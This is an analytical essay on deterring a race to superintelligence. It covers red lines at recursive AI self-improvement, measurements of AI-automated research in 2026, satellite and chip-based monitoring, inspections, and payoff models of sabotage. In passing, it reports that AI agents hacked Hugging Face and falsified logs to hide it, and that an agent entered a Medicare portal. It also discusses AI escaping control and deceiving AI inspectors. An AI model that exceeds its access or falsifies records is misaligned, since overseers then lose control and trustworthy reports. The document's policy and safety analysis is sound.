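MAIM's supporters consider the last line the most important. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times the pace of a human. Hendrycks spoke of 100,000 copies in his interview. By a crude count, the paper's example is the labour of a million researchers, but the paper assumes only a tenfold speed-up in progress, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

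A threat against recursion alone, in which AIs fully automate AI research, would leave most of the AI industry untouched and address both dominance and loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues think that loss of control would likely result from a full-speed recursion. Safeguards on present systems are unreliable, and developers cannot rehearse the later stages without risking the disaster they want to prevent. In a social media post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks called a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research "an example red line". He added that it would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

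The faster the recursion runs, the further a rival falls behind before it can respond. Suppose the rival needs three months to notice the recursion, confirm what it has seen and decide to act. At ten times the normal speed, the project would make 30 months of ordinary progress in that time. If it began with a six-month lead and the rival carried on at the old pace, its lead would grow to 33 months. At twice the normal speed, the project would make six months of progress and its lead would grow to nine months.

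How long a rival can safely wait also depends on how far away superintelligence was when the recursion started. If it was ten years of ordinary progress away, a tenfold speed-up shortens that to one year, and a rival that takes three months to decide still has nine in which to sabotage the project. If it was only 30 months away, the same speed-up shortens that to three months, and superintelligence arrives just as the rival decides. Nobody knows the speed-up or the distance in advance, so a government cannot work out whether this line would leave it enough time.

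### Too late and too gradual

Abecassis thinks that waiting until a rival deploys systems capable of a recursion means reacting as late as possible. He borrows the idea of "breakout" from nuclear arms control, where it means the step from permitted activity to a usable weapon. With AI, that step might be very short. A state could be running autonomous software development, which everyone accepts, and soon afterwards have a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. To catch it in between, a rival would need more precise monitoring and a faster response than he considers practically attainable.

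Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, not the days or weeks that would make the line useless. They may be right about the projections, but the worked example shows that months are a comfortable margin only if the speed-up is modest or the distance is long.

Abecassis also doubts that there would be a clear moment to respond to. AI research can easily advance by salami slicing, in steps too small to provoke a response, even when nobody intends it. A company might let its models write code, then run experiments, then decide which experiments to run. Each release would speed up the researchers a little more, and there might never be a visible point at which machines took over the research. Delaney describes a deliberate version, in which the United States slowly adds computing capacity and enlarges its training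 runs so that no sudden jump prompts China to intervene.

Governments could move the line back to the capabilities that make a recursion possible, but Abecassis finds problems there too. AI models improve broadly, so a model trained to program better will probably be better at AI research as well. A line that covered one would have to cover the other, which makes it hard to benefit from safe AI progress without provoking anybody. Developers also cannot predict a new model's capabilities, such as how good it will be at finding software vulnerabilities.

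Developers continue to improve a model after its main training, using further techniques and "scaffolding", software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. A model could therefore pass every test in development and cross the threshold for a response months later, without anyone training a new one. A foreign government would have to follow all of this from a distance, partly by interpreting the opinions of developers who are themselves unsure.

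Abecassis therefore wants to draw the line much earlier, at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. He acknowledges that this would change the aim of deterrence to stopping the development of advanced AI altogether, which would delay some of its other benefits. In return, governments would have something they could practically monitor and deny.

On his own checklist, an early line does better on the conditions about monitoring and communication, but probably worse on the credibility of the deterrer's will. A threat to attack a project that is about to produce superintelligence is at least believable, because the alternative might be subjugation. If the target were a chip factory, years before any danger, the other side would have to believe that a government would risk war over a remote possibility. The states concerned would also have to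 give up products their economies already depend on. Early lines are more plausible as terms of an agreement than as unilateral threats.

### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody has said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Laws also restrain people despite using deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja consider tax law, which mostly avoids such terms, particularly fragile. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. No published rule specifies what a jet or drone must do before NATO shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would not respond.

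Strategic ambiguity can help against salami slicing. If the limit is an exact number of chips, a rival knows how far it can safely go and can stop one chip short. If Washington does not know when Beijing would act, it has a reason to stop earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a line can be too vague, and they reject a threat tied to "AGI" because a rival would learn nothing useful from it. They would start with ambiguous lines and have governments clarify them through continuing talks.

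In these precedents, both sides know when a power grid has failed or a jet has crossed a border, and only the response is uncertain. With a recursion, whether anything has happened is uncertain too. NATO can also survive many incursions into its airspace, whereas a single completed recursion might be enough for dominance. Ambiguity is therefore better suited to discouraging a general drift towards recursion than to stopping a government that has decided to attempt one.

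If talks fail, a state can still show what it won't tolerate by using the lower steps of the escalation ladder. Delaney expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, well short of a nuclear strike, and that this would leave time to negotiate.

However, if a warning attack, the argument over what it meant and the reply together take two months, a recursion that speeds up research tenfold makes 20 months of progress in that time. Limited responses are therefore much more useful before a recursion starts, when a rival is still assembling the systems for one. Even then, a determined state might continue, but Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would still give it a reason to choose safer methods by making the riskiest ones less attractive. A line drawn at chip production could not have this effect, because it treats all uses of the chips alike.

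Delaney counts the lack of a clear line against MAIM, though he does not think it is fatal. He estimates that if China expected to lose nearly all its power, there is about a 60% chance it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. He puts the chance of the whole sequence, in which China expects this loss, takes such action, and the United States backs down, at about 25%. These numbers are one analyst's judgement, and he treats the three steps as largely independent, although each government's choice would depend on what it expected the other to do.

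### Measuring the recursion line in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies had begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, so the recursion line was no longer only a thought experiment. The most detailed figures came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and released a prototype R&D Automation Index on 17 September. The index applies a scale from the research group Epoch AI. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

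Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it had reached AL5, at which an AI would, by itself, find a problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution. The recursion line requires fully autonomous research, so by Anthropic's figures the company had not crossed it.

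The exact percentages are uncertain because Anthropic used its own product, Claude, to judge how much of the work Claude does. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the levels. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Anthropic plans to keep publishing such measurements and to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics.

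The scale also leaves room for salami slicing. A task would stay at AL4 as long as one person approved whatever the AI proposed, even if the approval had become a formality. A company could therefore come very close to a recursion in practice without reporting any AL5 work. A rival might prefer to set its line at some share of AL4 work, but it would have to defend an arbitrary number. It would also find out late, since Anthropic published the February and August figures together in September. A government with a line at 10% would have learned only then that the company had passed it at some point in the previous six months.

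OpenAI reported a different kind of milestone in *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of early September. It said that by its own measurements it had achieved an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities, so by definition it falls short of a recursion. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that OpenAI also disclosed in the post that it had paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's milestone and Anthropic's index measure different things, so an outsider cannot use them to tell which company is closer to a recursion.

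Neither figure shows how much faster AI itself is improving, which is what a rival most needs to know. Some measures of activity have risen sharply. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, describes an amended stock market filing in which Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The company called the process a feedback loop, in which each Claude helps to build the next. But the filing was written for investors, who would welcome such claims, and progress does not necessarily rise in proportion to the volume of code.

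An outside review in November estimated a far smaller gain in progress. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR used the company's own index of benchmark results and found that capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which METR widened to between 1.3 and 3 to account for other uncertainties. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. On the central figures, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7, somewhat less than a doubling.

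METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could also speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. In informal polls, some employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason not to base a red line on researchers' own estimates of their productivity.

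At 1.9 times the old speed, a three-month delay would set a rival back by less than six months of ordinary progress. That is serious, but far less than the 30 months it would lose if recursion made progress ten times as fast. A government that detected the acceleration of 2026 early would still have had time to consider its response.

### Automation and acceleration can come apart

An economic model by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the recursion line may be in the wrong place even if everyone can see it. They distinguish the full automation of AI research from what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster without any growth in human labour, training hardware or other outside inputs. Either can happen without the other. Progress at a fully automated laboratory might slow down because good ideas become harder to find or because the laboratory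 runs short of chips for experiments, while progress at one that still employs people might accelerate if AI helps them enough.

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets it at 1. The paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimates the last term at about 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

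The paper then roughly estimates the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a newer Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold, and the paper says the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It concludes that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining but seemed to be getting stronger.

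They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It relies on self-reports and an estimate of algorithmic progress from 2024, and it averages over a period in which the gain was probably rising. Cunningham also works at METR, so his paper and the November review are not fully independent. Still, the calculation gives a rival a more relevant sign to look for than the share of work done without human supervision.

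It also shows how a rival could attack unnecessarily. AI may speed up the parts of research where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, but those gains are limited. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress would jump, then slow as other parts of the research held it back. Or AI might become very good at improving algorithms without gaining the broader abilities that produce economic or military power. From abroad, either case could look like the start of a bid for dominance.

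### Could an outsider tell?

In late 2026 an outsider could be fairly confident that nobody had publicly claimed to have crossed the recursion line, but it was much harder to tell whether anyone had crossed it without saying so. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much the companies spend on running AI for their own research, which is one of the main quantities in their model.

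The evidence inside the companies has not always been strong either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the tests for autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees. A foreign government would be very unlikely to start or call off a sabotage campaign because of such a survey.

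METR had much better access for its November review, but Anthropic withheld from readers most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR warned that the public would have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. A rival state would want the same details to judge whether a recursion was near, and could also use them to start its own.

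METR's staff saw the confidential material left out of the public version and questioned the researchers over eleven weeks, but they could only place the speed-up between 1.3 and 3. Spies might obtain the same material and still be unable to narrow that range.

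## Could rivals tell that the line had been crossed?

A rival government would have much less information than METR's reviewers had at Anthropic. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that this lack of information is a critical weakness of MAIM. The superpowers have to follow each other's progress to know when to act, and he expects both to make mistakes, such as missing a breakthrough or mistaking ordinary work for a bid for dominance.

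### Which signs are visible from abroad?

Hardware is the easiest part of an AI project for outsiders to observe. Arnold calls computing power, chips and datacentres the "big three" signs of progress and thinks MAIM relies on them too heavily. New algorithms, model architectures and ways to learn from less data may matter just as much, but they exist as code and in researchers' heads, so satellites cannot photograph them.

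Arnold's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent considerably less than American companies spend on their leading models, and it credited better algorithms for part of the saving. Arnold quotes a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests that American intelligence agencies had not warned them. A secret state project would presumably be harder to follow than DeepSeek, a commercial company that let anyone download its model.

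Rivals would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, each decentralised to some degree, and several more in allied European countries. China can probably monitor its rival more easily for now, because security at American laboratories is lax. Chinese firms are harder for foreign spies to penetrate because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home, but many of them publish their models, which shows outsiders what the models can do. A threat works best on a state that expects to be caught, so if Beijing thinks Washington can see little of its research, the American threat will restrain China less than the Chinese threat restrains the United States.

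### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and mistakenly conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates. In the opposite case, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

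False alarms can easily outnumber true ones. Suppose a government is watching 100 suspicious foreign projects, of which 10 have crossed the red line. Its methods detect 90% of those, producing 9 true alarms. They also raise an alarm over 20% of the 90 projects that have not crossed the line, which adds 18 false alarms. Only 9 of the 27 alarms, or one in three, are true.

The numbers are invented, but any government looking for something rare would have the same difficulty. If only 1 project in 100 had crossed the line, about 1 in 23 alarms from the same methods would be true.

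A government might still act on a one-in-three chance that a project is dangerous. If an attack would succeed, it looks worthwhile at these odds when leaving a dangerous project alone would do more than twice as much harm as attacking a harmless one. Leaders who expect permanent subjugation could easily believe that it would, which is why Arnold considers the uncertainty so dangerous. He describes a spiral in which each side reasons that the other will attack if it thinks a breakthrough is close, and so concludes that it should attack first.

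The next table shows what better information would change, again for 100 suspected projects.

| Quality of information | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Dangerous projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 18 | 33% | 1 |
| Detection rises from 90% to 99% | 9.9 | 18 | 35% | 0.1 |
| False-alarm rate falls from 20% to 5% | 9 | 4.5 | 67% | 1 |
| A second, equally good source must agree | 8.1 | 3.6 | 69% | 1.9 |

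Ruling out harmless projects makes an alarm much more believable than catching nearly every dangerous one, which barely helps. But it requires evidence of what a project is doing, not only how big it is. Waiting for a second source to agree helps about as much, but it takes time and nearly doubles the number of dangerous projects missed. The two sources also have to be independent. If a satellite analyst and a spy both mistake a cloud service for a training run, their agreement adds no certainty.

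False alarms also weaken the threat. In the original example, crossing the line raises a project's chance of setting off an alarm from 20% to 90%. If the false-alarm rate were 60%, crossing would add only 30 percentage points, and a government that expected sabotage either way would have less reason to hold back.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM at least adds measures that reduce confusion, such as inspections and talks about red lines.

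This is a good answer to anyone who would prefer an unregulated race, but it does not show that deterrence would work. A threat based on bad information is unreliable, whoever is to blame for the information. The alternatives also differ in how much they depend on seeing what rivals do. A mistake about a Chinese laboratory would be less likely to start a war under Frelinger and Mueller's defensive strategy than under deterrence.

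### Finding datacentres and chips

States can look for datacentres from space without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how well this works for sites of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Satellites can reliably find sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw at least about 10 megawatts, mostly by spotting their cooling equipment. Below that size, the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

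| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Datacentres worldwide above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

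The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single piece of open research, in which a computer program found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, or may do worse against a state that is hiding its sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records can help identify a datacentre, because it uses about the same amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. But cryptocurrency mines have a similar pattern, and there are at least 137 of them in the United States. A foreign government would also need the local power company's cooperation to get the records, and a site that generates its own electricity does not appear in them.

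Hiding a large project is possible but hard. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that putting 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea is technically feasible under demanding conditions. Other states would have the best chance of noticing during construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and tracking systems follow the ships that lay power cables. A finished site would be much harder to find. Datacentres in old mines would be easier to maintain than underwater ones, and their builders could pass the work off as ordinary mining.

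Better algorithms will make the search harder. If they cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. A state that wants to dominate its rivals would probably still use as many chips as it could get. The trend matters more for loss of control, since a small project could become dangerous without being ahead of anyone.

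*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips instead of hunting for hidden datacentres. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could record each AI chip at the factory and follow it to its datacentre.

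But millions of chips have already left the factory. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but around a million might remain unaccounted for. If one owner had them all, they would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips.

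A location check tests whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. For example, a trusted server can send the chip a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method needs a chip with a secure identity that nobody can copy onto another machine. Many chips already have some security features, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues think in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that determined states could probably get around on-chip verification until engineers make substantial progress.

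Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show who is using it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas datacentres. Even a perfect location check would not detect this use, because the chip would be where it should be. Smuggling also remains a concern. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the US government was investigating a chip-industry executive that month over possible smuggling.

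### Finding out what the chips are doing

A government needs information from inside a datacentre to tell whether it is running a chatbot service or a recursion, and it can get some of this by spying. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a single unknown software flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. Stolen messages and plans can reveal a project's purpose, which measurements of electricity use cannot.

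Espionage is the most mature of these methods, since intelligence agencies already exist and can begin without an agreement. A target can resist by limiting the work to fewer people and keeping it off ordinary networks. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, perhaps with the help of AI. He adds that spying can increase tension, because it is hard to tell monitoring from the theft of research. A government that attacks because of stolen documents may be unable to show them without exposing its source, so its allies would have to trust its account.

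A project with thousands of employees has many potential whistleblowers who know what the project is for. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology and have many precedents. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their accounts. The results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A government can choose trusted staff and punish anyone who talks, and a smaller project has fewer people who might come forward. AI could make violations harder to detect, because a recursion, in which AI systems do the AI research, might leave only a handful of people who know what is happening.

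On-site inspection can provide the most detail, if a state allows it. Baker and colleagues describe how it might work for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The operator declares which models it is training and what code and data it is using. Meters record the chips' power use, and devices on the network copy some of the data that passes between chips. Inspectors repeat a sample of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides trust and check that the results match. They also add up all the declared work and compare it with how much the chips could have done. If the chips were busy for 1,000 hours and the declared work accounts for only 700, the operator must explain the other 300.

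An operator could try to cheat by writing code that looks harmless when inspectors rerun it, or by doing the forbidden work on chips it never declared. Inspection therefore has to be combined with a search for hidden chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out a working precedent for permanent monitoring in the nuclear field, where the International Atomic Energy Agency supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance. For AI, engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment. Drawing on published research and 18 interviews with experts, Baker and colleagues conclude that states "could eventually" verify compliance.

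Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about datacentres that inspectors can enter. If the instruments leave any doubt, the inspectors can insist that the operator switch the chips off, and can easily check that they are off. But Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the monitoring regime is already in place, and they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

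Even thorough inspectors could have trouble determining whether the recursion line had been crossed. They can tell from chip-hours that a datacentre is running thousands of AI agents, but not whether those agents are writing software for customers or designing the next model, or whether the human who approves their plans is really supervising them. To find out, they would have to read the work itself, which would expose a company's most valuable secrets to people employed by its rivals.

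Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems to inspect code and commands inside a datacentre and report only whether the operator was complying with the rules. Unlike a human inspector, the AI could then forget everything else it had seen. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible" and expect it to help mainly in the far future, when dangerous projects may need fewer chips. Arnold objects that such tools may not exist until research has passed the critical thresholds.

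Both governments would also have to trust the same AI inspector. Each would suspect the other of having trained it to overlook something, and an operator might learn to disguise forbidden work so that it passed inspection. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build verification that withstands highly capable AI adversaries. A small example is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. An inspector that relied on those logs would have read a false account. An AI inspector would have to be reliable even when other AI systems tried to deceive it, so this method depends on progress in direct control.

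### The circularity objection

Most of the better methods of detection need the cooperation of the state under suspicion. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to secure it. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state has to know when its rival crosses the red line before it can make a credible threat, but under MAIM it learns this from inspections that the rival would allow only under a credible threat.

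He sees one way out. A state could threaten to attack targets that are easier to see than a secret research project, such as ordinary datacentres or sites unrelated to AI, unless its rival accepted inspections. He says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. A government that opened its laboratories under such pressure might also show inspectors only what it wanted them to see.

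Hendrycks and Khoja think states can start with whatever their own spies discover and build on it. Poor information supports a weak threat, which may persuade a rival to be a little more open. That openness provides better information, which supports a more precise threat. States will not rush to accept verification without a strong reason, but Hendrycks and Khoja think the fear of sabotage gives them one.

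The figures from the false-alarm example suggest that this could work up to a point. One true alarm in three is poor grounds for an attack but good grounds for requesting an inspection. Suppose the government asks to inspect all 27 projects that raised an alarm, and the 9 dangerous ones refuse. If all 18 harmless ones agree, every refusal is a sign of danger. But harmless projects have secrets too, and if half of them also refuse, only 9 of the 18 refusals come from dangerous projects. An inspector that revealed only a verdict would help, because harmless projects would have less reason to refuse. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can itself count as evidence of a violation.

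Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent, but its history is less encouraging. President Eisenhower proposed mutual overflights in 1955, when the Soviet Union had strong reason to fear an American attack, and the Soviet leadership rejected them as spying. States signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021, as relations got worse, and China was never a member. So in this case openness followed good relations more than threats. Overflights would also be less useful for monitoring AI than for monitoring missile bases, because aerial photographs can't show a rival's algorithms.

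Some arms control began between hostile powers. In the 1972 agreements on strategic arms, the superpowers relied on their own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be an agreement to leave large datacentres visible from space, which would be much less demanding than inspections. Satellites would show where the largest clusters were, but not what was running on them.

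### What governments tell each other

A government can also learn about a rival's project from the rival itself. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a channel for the United States and China to communicate about AI incidents, and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese one uses "AI".

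The announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

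Analysts who spoke to VOA suggested what it might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that got into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A prompt warning in such a case could keep the victim from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other government.

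The channel would do much less to reveal a bid for dominance. A government that had lost control of an AI might want its rival's help, or at least its patience, but one that was close to superintelligence and still in control would have no reason to use the channel.

The dialogue was due to continue in November, when Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share methods of testing AI and set up direct alerts. After the meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It would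 also be very hard to verify from outside, because a foreign observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer or a machine chose the target.

Triolo told VOA that before the channel could work, both governments would need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, the information may take months to arrive. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. A rival facing a fast recursion would need to know sooner. That delay occurred even though Australia is an ally of the United States and nobody stood to gain a military advantage from the incident. A state that had secretly begun a recursion would have far more reason to hide it from its rivals.

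## Would sabotage and sanctions be strong enough to deter, and what would they risk?

Even if a government could monitor a rival's laboratories perfectly, it would still need a threat strong enough to deter the rival. In Abecassis's checklist, the threat's strength depends on the deterrer's capability and will, and on whether the threat outweighs what the rival hopes to gain. Simple algebra shows how these conditions affect one another.

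### When a state holds back

Take a state that is considering an intelligence recursion. Let V be its payoff if the project succeeds, S its payoff if it holds back, and M its payoff if a rival sabotages the project. Let p be the chance that a rival attacks and the attack works. Going ahead brings V with probability 1 − p and M with probability p, so the state does better by holding back if

S > (1 − p)V + pM

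As long as success is worth more than being sabotaged, this rearranges to

p > (V − S) / (V − M)

If a state values success at 100 and holding back at 0, and sabotage takes away only the project, then a sabotaged attempt is also worth 0. The state loses nothing by trying, however good the saboteurs are, and deterring it would require a probability of successful sabotage above 1, which is impossible.

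Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised this objection to MAIM. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses essentially as much by halting its own AI development as by being attacked, because it loses the programme either way.

If the target would lose more than the project in an attack, sabotage can deter with a lower probability of success. With M at −50, the required probability is only 0.67. The table shows some other cases. All the values are invented, so only the way this threshold moves matters.

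| Case | V | S | M | Chance of sabotage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage costs the same as holding back | 100 | 0 | 0 | More than 1 (impossible) |
| Sabotage also destroys other assets | 100 | 0 | −50 | 0.67 |
| The same, and the state fears losing control of its AI | 40 | 0 | −50 | 0.44 |
| Sabotage destroys other assets, and the state expects its rival to race if it stops | 100 | −40 | −50 | 0.93 |
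| Sabotage only delays success | 100 | 0 | 40 | 1.67 (impossible) |

Whether the objection holds depends on where the red line is. A state that only has to avoid a recursion keeps its chatbots, its programming assistants and the datacentres that run them. A missile strike could destroy those datacentres as well as the project, so S is well above M. If the red line is at advanced chips, a state that obeys it has already given up most of what an attack could destroy. Mild sabotage also weakens the threat, because a state whose training run is spoiled loses little besides time.

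Fear of losing control lowers V, the average value the state places on building a superintelligence. In the third row, the state sees a 20% chance that its superintelligence escapes, and it values that outcome at −200, so V falls to 40. This makes the state easier to deter only because an attack would also harm it. If M were 0, the threshold would be 1 whether V was 100 or 40. If V falls below S, fear is enough to stop the state without any threat.

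Fear of the rival, however, makes a state harder to deter. If the state expects its rival to race ahead as soon as it stops, holding back is no longer safe, and the threshold rises to 0.93. A government that threatens sabotage while continuing its own recursion therefore weakens the threat. Delaney expects that China would likely provoke escalation if it attacked American AI projects while racing ahead with its own, and that offering to slow down together would make it easier for the United States to accept limits.

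The last row is the biggest problem for MAIM, because Abecassis of MIRI argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. If a late success is still worth 40, the state should go ahead even if an attack is certain. But much of the value of success may come from being first. When Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind, a six-month delay would have erased the United States' entire lead. The United States could still have built superintelligence, but not before a rival that had kept working, and such a late success might be worth little more than holding back.

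Abecassis points out that many governments are averse to risk, so a high chance of wasting a huge investment might stop them even if going ahead would be the better choice on average. He also thinks that fear, ambition or a sense of crisis could lead leaders to accept risks they would normally refuse. It isn't clear which tendency is stronger, and the same government might show both in different years.

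### Models in which states fear the technology

Most published models of the race leave out sabotage and are used to test whether the danger of the technology could be enough to make states stop. *Against racing to AGI* starts from the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4 to a state, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. The paper then lowers the value of racing alone to 3, because winning may not bring dominance, and the value of a mutual race to 1, because of the added risk of catastrophe. With these values, a state gains nothing by racing if it expects its rival to hold back, but it still does slightly better by racing if it expects its rival to race.

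*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, presents a more detailed model. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% chance that, if it wins, its superintelligence escapes control and ruins both countries. The important variable is C, which measures how bad that ruin would be relative to the benefit of winning safely. At C = 2, the ruin is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

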